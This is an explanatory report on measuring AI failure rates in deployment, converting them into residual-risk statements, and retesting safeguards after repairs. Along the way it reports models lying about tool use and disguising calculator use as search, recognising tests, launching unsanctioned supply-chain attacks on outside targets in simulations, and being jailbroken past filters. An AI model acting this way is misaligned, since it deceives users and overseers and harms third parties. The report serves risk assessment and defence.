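| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% | 94% |

The percentages of users and messages measure exposure, or how often an occasion for failure arises, though they are often mistaken for failure rates. Irina Raicu of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put weekly users at 800 million. On that figure, about 560,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million showed signs of suicidal planning or intent.

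OpenAI reported how much the failure rates fell, but not the rates themselves. A 65% drop could be from 10% of replies to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%, which is a large difference with so many users. For psychosis and emotional reliance, the difficult tests showed a bigger improvement than live use did, so a reader who saw only the test scores would have been too optimistic.

OpenAI cautions that small changes in method can substantially change its estimates of how often such rare conversations occur, and that future figures may not be comparable. It also has to accept false alarms to catch a useful share of these conversations. The clinicians who judged replies agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so no human or automated judge could have matched all of them.

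### Noticing that the rate has doubled

Comparing two periods is the same kind of problem as comparing two filters. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from p₁ to p₂, with a one-sided 5% risk of a false alarm, the number needed in each period is about:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The two constants come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, n is about 18,500 conversations in each period. Reading that many at two minutes each takes over 600 hours. If the bank's staff read 2,000 conversations a month, they will need more than nine months to collect the second sample, and by then the doubled rate will have caused about 900 extra disclosures. Detecting a tenfold rise, from 0.1% to 1%, takes about 830 conversations in each period.

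The classifier can give an earlier warning because it runs on every conversation. If it catches all the additional disclosures, a rise in the disclosure rate from 0.1% to 0.2% increases the number of flags from about 500 a month to about 600, more than chance would normally produce. But the extra flags could be harmless. A new savings product might lead more customers to mention account numbers, so staff need to read a fresh sample of flagged conversations before drawing any conclusion. And if the chatbot starts to fail in a way the classifier doesn't detect, the number of flags won't change.

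### Replaying old conversations with a new version

Sampling live traffic reveals failures only after customers have encountered them. OpenAI also tests a new model before release by giving it old conversations, a five-step method that Williams and colleagues call deployment simulation.

1. Choose users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and delete everything after each chosen message.
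2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before, and add any to the list of known ones.
4. Have a judge count each kind on the list. The resulting rates are the forecast.
5. After release, use the same judge on real conversations with the new model, and compare.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four models in the GPT-5 series. The table gives some of their results for GPT-5.4. These results are among the few absolute failure rates from live use that any developer has published.

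| Failures per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Lying about the use of tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 89 | 92 | 110 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |
| Disallowed self-harm content | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

A language model judged the replies. If it wrongly flagged 2 in every 100,000 for self-harm content, false alarms would make up more than half of the 3.7 flagged per 100,000.

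OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports forecasts for three models, which were too high or too low by a median factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The behavior was 21 times as common as forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real service, and estimate that the largest error would otherwise have been a factor of about 2.5. They have since fixed one of these differences.

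A simpler forecast, which assumes each rate will stay the same as for the last model, did about as well overall. Replay was better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. It had an advantage when rates changed, coming closer for eight of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. These cases matter most because the bank would mostly use replay to find out whether an update changes anything, but there are few of them.

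Replay can also find kinds of failure that nobody was looking for. Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of replayed conversations would have caught calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, before that model's release. This is limited evidence that the search would find other failures, because it covers one fairly common behaviour that they already knew about.

OpenAI doesn't expect replaying past conversations with a new model to measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Replay also stops after one reply, so it can't show how a customer would react to the new model's answer. Past attackers aimed their messages at the old model and its refusals, so replay provides little evidence about attackers who adapt to the new one. And if a new feature attracts new uses, last month's conversations won't include them.

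Replay largely avoids the problem of models recognizing that they are being tested. The copy of GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, about the same share as for real conversations.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions have effects. If the bank's chatbot can send payments, a replay must not send them again. Williams and colleagues used a second model to simulate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They then gave another model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and had it pick the real one. With a basic simulation, it chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. When the simulating model also had the original session, the code files and records of past tool responses, this rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing.

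### Repeated attacks, complaints and incidents

Some operators run a fixed set of attacks on a schedule. If the bank sends its chatbot the same 500 attacks every night, a jump in their success rate beyond normal variation means that something in the system has changed. This is a good way to discover that a supplier has updated the model without saying so. The set does not include attacks invented since the bank put it together, and the success rate does not estimate the failure rate among customers.

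A fixed set of hard cases may not show whether live failures will become more or less common. OpenAI keeps a collection of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 comparisons between successive models where the live failure rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, tests on this collection correctly predicted the direction of the change seven times, about what would be expected by chance. Replay correctly predicted the direction 12 times.

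User complaints are easy to collect and can reveal failures that nobody had thought to define. But they don't give a reliable failure rate. Ten complaints could mean about 200 disclosures if one in 20 leads to a complaint, or about 50 if one in five does. Complaints may also double because the bank has added a "report a problem" button. And the customer harmed by a disclosure may never complain, because they have no way of knowing that a stranger has read their balance.

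Users often reveal a failure without formally reporting it, for example by telling the chatbot it is wrong. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how a reasoning model can use such reactions to detect unknown kinds of misbehaviour. This would catch a wrong interest rate that the customer notices, but not an error the customer believes or a harmful answer the customer wanted.

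Incident counts have similar gaps because they include only failures that somebody noticed and considered serious enough to record. They therefore give a minimum number of failures. Calculating a failure rate also requires the number of conversations in the same period.

### What gets in the way

In 2025, CAISI, the NIST center that ran the agent-hijacking experiment, asked practitioners why monitoring is difficult. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4) reports the results. It draws on three workshops, with 33 people from US federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 participants from NIST's AI Consortium, and on a review of 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements into six kinds of monitoring. The table illustrates these kinds with examples from the bank.

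| Kind of monitoring | What it checks | Example for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | whether the system still works as intended | share of correct answers about fees |
| Operational | whether the service runs consistently | slow replies and outages |
| Human factors | how people and the system interact | customers who trust wrong answers |
| Security | vulnerability to attack and misuse | success rate of hidden instructions |
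| Compliance | adherence to laws and policies | whether required warnings appear |
| Large-scale impacts | wider effects on people | customers who stop seeking human advice |

A disclosure falls under security if someone was trying to cause it and under functionality otherwise, so a disclosure rate can belong partly to each category. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap.

One of the main obstacles to measuring functionality is the lack of correct answers to compare with. Staff know what the chatbot should say in a test, but once it is in use someone has to work that out for each conversation, and the answer may arrive late or never. The bank can check within minutes whether an account belongs to the customer who is logged in, but may not learn for years that the chatbot gave bad advice about a mortgage. Drift is hard to detect for the same reason. Workshop participants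 also lacked agreed baselines for measuring change and thresholds for action.

Other obstacles are organisational. Records of a single conversation may be spread across several companies' computers, and neither the bank nor the model's developer sees the whole system. Monitoring costs money and needs staff who are hard to hire. Companies also have little incentive to report their own failures. The workshops and papers show what practitioners find difficult, but not how common or serious each difficulty is.

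### Privacy limits

Reading customers' conversations puts their privacy at risk, because reviewers at the bank would see balances, debts and family disputes. Masking these details can hide failures. If software blacks out every account number, a reviewer can't tell whether the chatbot showed a customer someone else's. The software could instead replace each number with a label such as "own account" or "other account", so the reviewer could still tell whose number was shown.

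Privacy rules also limit which conversations a rate covers. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, all traffic from other companies' software and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. If people choose temporary chats for their most sensitive questions, the published rates may be too low for those topics. The rates exclude chatbots like the bank's, so the bank has to measure its own rates.

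Outsiders have even less access. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) ask whether public conversations could stand in for private ones. Williams and colleagues tested this with WildChat, a set of conversations that volunteers donated in 2023 and 2024 in return for free use of ChatGPT. When they replayed 100,000 of these with each of three newer models, their forecasts of live rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. WildChat predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time. This makes it a useful rough check for auditors, but its conversations came from ChatGPT users and may be a poorer guide to other companies' models.

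### When to test again

Participants in the NIST workshops asked how often to re-evaluate a system and whether to do it on set dates or after certain events, which Rao and colleagues list as open questions. The methods above suggest doing both. The bank's policy might look like this.

- Before any change to the model, instructions, tools, data or filters, replay last month's conversations and run the set of attacks.
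- When the number of flags rises or falls sharply, read a new sample from both groups. A fall may mean that the classifier has stopped working.
- When the chatbot opens to a new group of customers or a new language, draw a random sample from that group.
- After a serious disclosure, or when someone publishes a new kind of attack, have red-teamers look for the same weakness.
- If none of these has happened for three months, take a random sample anyway.

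The bank should set the thresholds in advance and make them fairly strict. If it tracks 20 kinds of failure every week and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, it can expect about one false alarm a week, and staff will soon ignore the alarms. It should also keep a set of old, labelled conversations. Whenever it changes the judge, it can run the new one on that set to see how much of an apparent rise or fall in the failure rate comes from the change of judge.

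Failures found in use can become new tests. In a post on models that work on long tasks, OpenAI says it paused internal use of a new model after several incidents and built tests from the failures it had seen. It reports that improving the results on these tests led to safer behaviour in use, and that tests are most useful when their tasks match real ones in length and variety. If the bank builds tests from its confirmed disclosures, it will have a harder and more relevant set of attacks, but it will still need random samples to estimate how often customers encounter a failure.

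## How is a failure rate turned into a statement of residual risk?

The bank may know that its chatbot discloses something in 0.1% of conversations and still not know whether that costs it a few apologies a month or a lawsuit. To turn a failure rate into an amount of harm, risk managers multiply it by three other quantities:

expected harm in a period = exposure × failure rate × share of failures that later safeguards miss × harm per failure

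"Expected" means the average over many such periods. The share that later safeguards miss matters most when a system has several safeguards in a row, so this invented example has two. A company runs an AI agent that reads incoming email and pays invoices. Some emails contain hidden instructions to pay a thief. A filter screens each email, and an employee has to approve each payment before it is sent.

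| Term | Invented figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 2 million tasks a month, of which 1 in 10,000 carries an attack | 200 attacks |
| Failure rate | 3% of attacks succeed against the filter and the agent | 6 fraudulent payments prepared |
| Share missed later | the employee catches 80% and misses 20% | 1.2 losses |
| Harm per failure | $5,000 | $6,000 a month |

On these figures the residual risk is an average loss of $6,000 a month, but the total will vary widely from month to month. Even if every figure is exactly right, the company should expect no losses in about 30% of months and three or more in about 12%.

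The failure rate and the exposure have to use the same trial unit. The company counts single emails, so it needs the success rate of a single email. If it used a rate for 15 attempts, such as the 20% for GPT-5.6 Sol, it would estimate 40 fraudulent payments a month instead of 6.

### Which figure is least known?

The company can read the number of tasks from its logs, but not the number of attacks. If staff read 10,000 random tasks and found one attack, the true share of tasks containing an attack could be anywhere from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. A classifier would find more attacks, but only of the kinds it recognises. The share can also change quickly, because thieves who hear that the agent pays invoices will send it more email.

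The failure rate is usually the best-measured term. Suppose 12 of 400 test attacks succeeded. The estimate is 3%, and the upper confidence bound is about 4.8%, which the company rounds up to 5%. At that rate, the agent would prepare 10 fraudulent payments a month, the employee would miss two, and the expected loss would be $10,000.

The share of failures that later safeguards miss comes from tests of those safeguards. Only safeguards already in operation count, so an approval step planned for next month does not reduce this month's risk.

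Estimates of harm per failure come from past losses, insurance claims or judgment, and an average of past losses can be badly wrong. Suppose 99% of fraudulent payments cost $1,000 and 1% cost $401,000, so the average loss is $5,000. There is a 60% chance that the first 50 losses include none of the large ones. The company would then put the average at $1,000, a fifth of the true figure, after collecting data for almost three and a half years.

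For deliberate attacks, the least certain figure is usually the number of attacks. If 1 in 1,000 tasks contained an attack instead of 1 in 10,000, the expected loss would be $60,000, a much bigger change than going from 3% to 5% makes. For rare, severe accidents, harm per failure is usually the less certain figure.

### Safeguards that fail together

The $6,000 estimate assumes that attacks that get past the filter are as easy for the employee to spot as any others, but they are probably harder to spot. Suppose some of the 200 attacks are crude and the rest are disguised.

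| Kind of attack | Attacks a month | Succeed against the filter and agent | Share the employee would catch | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 160 | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| Disguised | 40 | 6 | 40% | 3.6 |

The filter removes the crude attacks, so the employee sees only the six that succeeded, all of them disguised, and catches 40% of those. A test on a random set of attacks would give a catch rate of 80%, because an employee who saw all 200 would catch 160. At the 40% rate, 3.6 losses a month remain, or $18,000, which is three times the first estimate. At the 5% upper bound, the monthly loss would be $30,000.

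The correct calculation for two safeguards is:

chance that both miss = chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses, given that the first missed

Multiplying the two overall miss rates gives the same answer only if the safeguards fail independently. In the example, the correlation between their misses is only about 0.18, yet it triples the losses. If the company knew only that the first safeguard misses 3% and the second misses 20%, the expected loss could be anything from zero, if the employee caught all six payments, to $30,000, if the employee caught none.

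Safeguards can also fail together because they are built on similar language models. An employee who trusts the filter may approve payments without reading them, particularly if nearly all of them are genuine. An attacker may also use one weakness to exploit another, as OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that acts on a user's behalf, which it at first thought were unexploitable because of OpenAI's other protections. Assessing the flaws separately would therefore have put the risk near zero. But when CAISI's testers combined them with an agent-hijacking attack, the combination succeeded about half the time.

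The safest way to estimate the combined rate is to attack the whole system with every safeguard on and count the losses. This takes many trials. If the employee caught 5 of the 12 test attacks that got past the filter and the agent, the employee's true catch rate could be anywhere from 15% to 72%. The expected loss would then be between about $8,000 and $25,000 a month, even if the other figures were exact. The company would have to send about 3,300 attacks for 100 to reach the employee. It could save effort by reusing attacks that have already got past the filter and mixing them into the employee's ordinary work, as long as it replaces them when the filter changes.

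### Rates measured with safeguards off

Many of the most alarming published rates exclude the effect of later safeguards. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (September 2026) examines whether OpenAI's model would attack outsiders during a security exercise, as other models had done in AISI's July incident. Language models simulated the whole exercise, so no action had any real effect. AISI also switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, filters that OpenAI designed to block this kind of activity, to measure what the model attempts when nothing intervenes.

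A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed one against a simulated target outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say only the listed local systems were in scope.

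The 29.2% was measured with OpenAI's classifiers off, so it is not a residual rate, just as the six fraudulent payments the email agent prepares are not six losses. If the classifiers stopped 90% of these attacks, 2.9% of runs would end in one, and if they stopped 99%, 0.29% would. The test can't show which is closer. Nor can OpenAI safely assume the catch rate from tests in which people ask for hacking help, because here the model starts the attack itself. AISI suggests that preventing harm may also require monitoring and sandboxing (confining the model to an isolated computer), but warns that both could become less reliable as models improve.

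The 29.2% is not quite an inherent rate either, because the model's own training was still in place. It also applies only to security exercises that AISI modelled on earlier incidents. In a different simulation, on internal coding tasks, OpenAI reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software-security company Socket, gives the counts as 34 flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks and 73 for Sol. Astra therefore did nearly five times worse than Sol in AISI's test and about twice as well in OpenAI's. These results can both be right, because the tests used different tasks and definitions of failure. A company that uses Astra for ordinary programming would do better to start from the 34 flags, and one that uses it for security exercises from the 29.2%.

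According to AISI, the main limitation of its result is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. The measured rate could then be too low, as with any model that recognises a test, or too high if Astra attacked more freely because it believed nothing was real.

AISI's December 2026 test left out even more protection. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a hardened simulated company network in all 12 attempts. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect performance with the safeguards used in public. The network also had no security staff to detect and respond to an intruder, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC)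 cautioned that the test does not prove that a model could evade a capable security team.

Results with safeguards off still show how heavily the case for release depends on the safeguards. In the December test, the median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. If attackers gain access to models like these, lower costs could expose a company to more attacks even if its own system has not changed.

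### Safety cases

A safety case gives reasons to believe that the figures in the formula apply to the deployed system, which the formula itself does not show. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines a safety case, following a British defence standard, as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The paper distinguishes an inability case, the argument that the model is not capable of the harm, from a control case, the argument that safeguards prevent a capable model from causing it.

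Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote a control case for a hypothetical assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. A novice here has little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer wants to show that the assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm, and breaks that claim into smaller ones:

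- The assistant can add that much risk only by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
- Tests of the safeguards give a cautious estimate of the risk now and a month ahead, and this estimate is below the limit.
- If the estimate starts to approach the limit, the developer will strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month.
- The safeguards will stay in place for as long as people use the assistant.

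To support the second claim, the developer pays red-teamers large sums to get harmful requests past the safeguards and records how many requests each person completes over time. The red-teamers attack refusal training and the filters together, so the developer doesn't have to assume that these safeguards fail independently. Account bans are harder to include, because a red-teamer who keeps losing accounts has less time to attack. The developer therefore tells red-teamers when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account.

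Setting out the argument this way makes weak evidence easier to find. Clymer and colleagues list only expert assessment as evidence for several claims, such as that the test requests represent what novices would ask. Another claim is that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. Part of the evidence for this in 2025 was that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. A developer writing this case today would need better evidence because GPT-5.2 has succeeded at recognising OpenAI's tests, although this does not prove that it fakes good behaviour in them.

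### A quantitative model of misuse

The hypothetical developer also needs to convert the red-teamers' hours into an amount of risk. For this, Clymer and colleagues built what they call an uplift model, where uplift means the risk that the assistant adds to the risk that already exists. The basic equation is:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, and p(t) is the chance that a novice succeeds after spending time t. The function f(t) describes how much time novices are willing to spend, so the integral is the average chance of success across all attempts. The developer calculates the risk with the assistant and without it, and the difference is the uplift.

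In this model, safeguards work by wasting the novice's time. If a novice completes Q requests a day without safeguards, then r requests take r/Q days. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes a further E(r) days, the novice reaches the same chance of success later:

p with safeguards (r/Q + E(r)) = p without safeguards (r/Q)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten attempts a year, and that half the novices give up after 30 days and the other half after 90. Each day of useful work requires two more days of evading the safeguards. A novice therefore gets as much done in 90 days with safeguards as in 30 days without them, and as much in 30 days with safeguards as in 10 days without them.

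| Situation | Success after 30 days | Success after 90 days | Average | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 1% | 0.55% | 0.055 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 2% | 10% | 6% | 0.6 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.2% | 2% | 1.1% | 0.11 |

The assistant adds 0.545 successful attempts a year without safeguards and 0.055 with them. The safeguards remove 90% of the added risk, but the safeguarded assistant still doubles the risk that would exist without the assistant. A risk statement should therefore give the baseline as well as the reduction.

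Clymer and colleagues also simulated what happens if someone discovers a universal jailbreak, a method that gets any request past the safeguards. The risk rises gradually, because each attempt to cause harm takes weeks or months. In their example, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, so a developer that responds within one month would be in time. Both periods depend on values the researchers chose for illustration. They acknowledge that the approach does not yet work for harms that need only a few requests or a few days.

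The model also assumes that attempts are independent and that novices make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and concede that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose conservative values.

### Is the precision false?

A figure such as $18,000 a month depends on a number of attacks that is partly a guess, even though the figure looks like a measurement. One remedy is to give each term a range and carry the ranges through the calculation. Suppose the email company is 90% sure that each figure is within a certain factor of its estimate: 5 for the number of attacks, 1.6 for the success rate, 1.5 for the share that the employee misses, and 3 for the harm. A computer can draw a value for each term from its range, multiply the values, and repeat this thousands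 of times.

If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 90% of the results will be within a factor of about 7.7 of $18,000, or between $2,300 and $140,000 a month. Taking the worst value of every term at once would give about $650,000, which is far too pessimistic. The average is about $39,000, more than twice the middle estimate, because the high results are much further from the middle than the low ones. A company setting money aside for losses should use the average.

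The ranges also show that more red-teaming would add little here, and that the company would do better to search its email for attacks. Knowing the success rate exactly would reduce the factor only from 7.7 to 7.3, while knowing the number of attacks exactly would reduce it to 3.5.

A range this wide may still be enough to make a decision. If the company could prevent nearly all the losses by letting the agent pay only known suppliers, at a cost of $1,000 a month in staff time, the change would be worthwhile anywhere in the range. Comparisons between controls are even less sensitive to the uncertainty. On the middle estimates, halving the filter's miss rate would save $9,000 a month, while training the employee to catch 60% instead of 40% would save $6,000. With ten times as many attacks, both savings would be ten times larger, and the better filter would still save more.

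Rating the risk "low" or "moderate" still involves guesswork. One manager may use "low" for a 1% chance and another for a chance of 1 in 100,000, without either noticing that they disagree. If the company instead writes "1 in 10,000 tasks carries an attack", its security staff can object that they see more. The company can also check its forecast of 3.6 losses a month against its records. It should expect about 22 losses in six months, so if it records 60, at least one of its figures is wrong.

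Estimates for rare catastrophes can't be checked this way, and the charge of false precision is much stronger against them. Suppose experts put the annual chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million. The expected harm is then between $100,000 and $100 million a year. No practical number of tests without a failure can narrow a range of such small probabilities, and waiting for actual disasters to narrow it would be absurd. The average also hides the size of the loss, which matters most because a company that could pay $100 million every year could not pay $1 trillion at once.

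Expert judgment is a weak substitute for data in estimating residual risk. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI, which employs some of the most experienced testers in the field, predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into its hardened network. Both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so that year. This is only one forecast, but safety cases rely on similar judgments.

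Using cautious figures throughout does not solve the problem either. If each of the formula's four terms is twice its likely value, the result is 16 times too high. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations which are too conservative risk "crying wolf" and burdening developers needlessly. They argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. Their argument is convincing for comparing safeguards or working out how quickly a developer has to respond, but much less so for declaring a catastrophe acceptably unlikely based on the model's final figure. For catastrophic harms, the developer should report the parts it can measure, such as the hours needed to evade the safeguards and the time needed to repair them. It should give the overall probability only as a range, with the names of the people who judged it.

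### A model risk statement

A risk statement needs an expiry date because its figures go out of date even if nobody changes the system. Engadget reports that after the December test, the NCSC advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. The example safety case covers only the next month. A quarter may be reasonable for the email agent, because its losses are small and show up in the accounts, provided that the statement expires early if certain events occur.

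The company's statement might read as follows, using the invented figures above. The company's managers decide separately whether the risk is acceptable, within any legal limits.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Scope | Fraudulent payments caused by hidden instructions in email to the invoice agent, in its December 2026 configuration with the filter and employee approval on. Excludes data theft, honest payment errors and any single loss above $500,000. |
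| Period | January to March 2027. All amounts are per month. |
| Estimate | 3.6 losses, or $18,000, as a middle estimate. The average after allowing for uncertainty is $39,000. |
| Bound | 95% confidence that the expected loss is below $140,000, given the ranges assumed for all four terms. If only the attack success rate is uncertain, the bound is $30,000. |
| Measured | 12 of 400 test attacks succeeded against the filter and the agent. The employee caught 5 of those 12. |
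| Assumed | 2 million tasks a month; 1 in 10,000 carries an attack, within a factor of 5; average loss of $5,000, within a factor of 3; attackers no more skilled than the red team. |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027, or earlier if the company changes the model, instructions, tools, filter or approval step, if someone publishes an attack that beats the filter, or if the company records more than 10 losses in a month. |

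## Does testing lower the risk, or only describe it?

The email company's red team got 12 of its 400 attacks past the filter and the agent. The day after the test, the company still expects to lose $18,000 a month, because nobody has changed anything yet. How much the test lowers that loss depends on what happens next:

loss prevented = current loss × share found × share acted on × share that the repairs remove

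Suppose the test finds the weaknesses behind 75% of the losses, the company acts on 80% of those findings, and the repairs remove 70% of the losses they address. These figures are invented, but multiplying them shows that the monthly loss would fall by 42%, or $7,560. If the repairs block only the exact emails the red team sent, and so remove 10% of the losses they address instead of 70%, the monthly loss falls by $1,080.

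### From a finding to a repair

When someone reports a way past the safeguards of GPT-5.6, OpenAI says its staff "reproduce, mitigate and retest". The attempt to reproduce an attack can fail because language models answer partly at random. If an attack works 5% of the time, an engineer who tries it 20 times has a 36% chance of seeing no success and wrongly closing the report. The engineer would need 59 attempts to bring that chance below 5%.

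Staff also have to rate the severity of the finding, since they can't repair everything at once. The industry has no agreed scale for this. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes one with four criteria, which the company is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others:

- how far the attack takes someone beyond what other available tools can do
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
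- how little skill and effort it takes to use
- how easily someone could find or learn it

According to the same post, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with filters against hacking requests. Amazon researchers found a way to make the model identify software flaws despite the filters, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. On June 12 the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

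The company disputed the severity from the start. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), it described the finding as a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". It then gave the same task to other models, and all of them, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The US center CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and the model returned the next day. The Decoder reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* that the new filter also blocks more harmless programming requests, but Anthropic does not say how many.

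The 99% figure applies to the technique that Anthropic trained the filter to stop, so it is weak evidence of how well the filter stops variants. If weaker models could already do the same thing, as Anthropic argues, blocking it in Fable 5 can't have removed much risk. The new filter may have helped return the model to sale more than it reduced risk.

### Why a retest needs new attacks

A repair can stop the reported attack and still fail against a slightly different one. Suppose the email company has collected 100 successful attacks, which its red team developed from ten ideas, and trains a new filter on 80 of them. If it chose the 80 at random, most of the remaining 20 will be rewordings of attacks in the training data, and the retest will overstate how well the filter works. A better test would withhold every attack based on two of the ten ideas. In one comparison of filters, Anthropic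 tested only on attacks by red-teamers whose work had never been used in training. This is a sensible precaution, but the training and test attacks may still overlap because different people can have the same idea.

Retesting only the attacks that succeeded makes a repair look more effective than it is. Some of those attacks succeeded by luck and will fail the second time even without a repair, as up to half did when Dziemian and colleagues replayed them. The company should therefore run the same attacks on the old and new versions at the same time and compare the success rates. It should then have testers who know about the repair try to defeat it, as a real attacker would.

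The retest also has to use the version that customers will get. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK's AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. AISI could not verify the final version because of a configuration problem, so nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the updates had worked.

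### Anthropic's filters, before and after

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, introduced in 2025, have one of the fullest public records of repair and retesting. They are filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic lists permitted and forbidden subjects in ordinary language, has a language model generate examples of each, and trains the filters on those examples. In the 2025 design, one filter checks the user's message, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

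Anthropic first invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with prizes of up to $15,000. They had to find a single method that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% interval: about 3,200 to 7,400), and nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But they found a fault in the surrounding software, which let a little text through after the filter had flagged it.

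Anthropic then ran automated tests on a later, less restrictive version of the filters. This version raised refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic reports that 86% of 10,000 machine-written attacks succeeded without the filters and 4.4% succeeded with them.

A public challenge in February 2025 gave a less favorable result. The Decoder's *Jailbreak update* (2025) reported that one participant had passed all eight levels within six days, after about 300,000 messages and 3,700 hours of work by all participants. By the end, four of the 339 active participants had passed every level, and Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak. These results are consistent with the 4.4%, because that figure is an average over a fixed set of attacks, while the challenge measured whether anyone could get through at all.

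In further testing, Anthropic found that attackers could exploit the use of two separate filters, neither of which checked the whole exchange. The successor design, published in January 2026, checks each answer together with its question. The table compares the older design with three newer ones. A high-risk bypass is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

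| Design | Red-team queries | High-risk bypasses | Bypasses per million queries | Real requests refused | Computing cost (old design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters (old) | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One combined filter | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap filter first, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

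The final version's bypass rate is 73% lower than the old design's, but the counts are small. If the two designs were equally weak, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur about 15% of the time. Pooling the three newer designs gives better evidence, because if they were no better than the old one, they would account for 8 or fewer of the 21 bypasses less than 5% of the time. Both calculations treat queries as independent, which they aren't, because one person may send thousands while working on a single idea. The designs also guarded different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and prizes between rounds.

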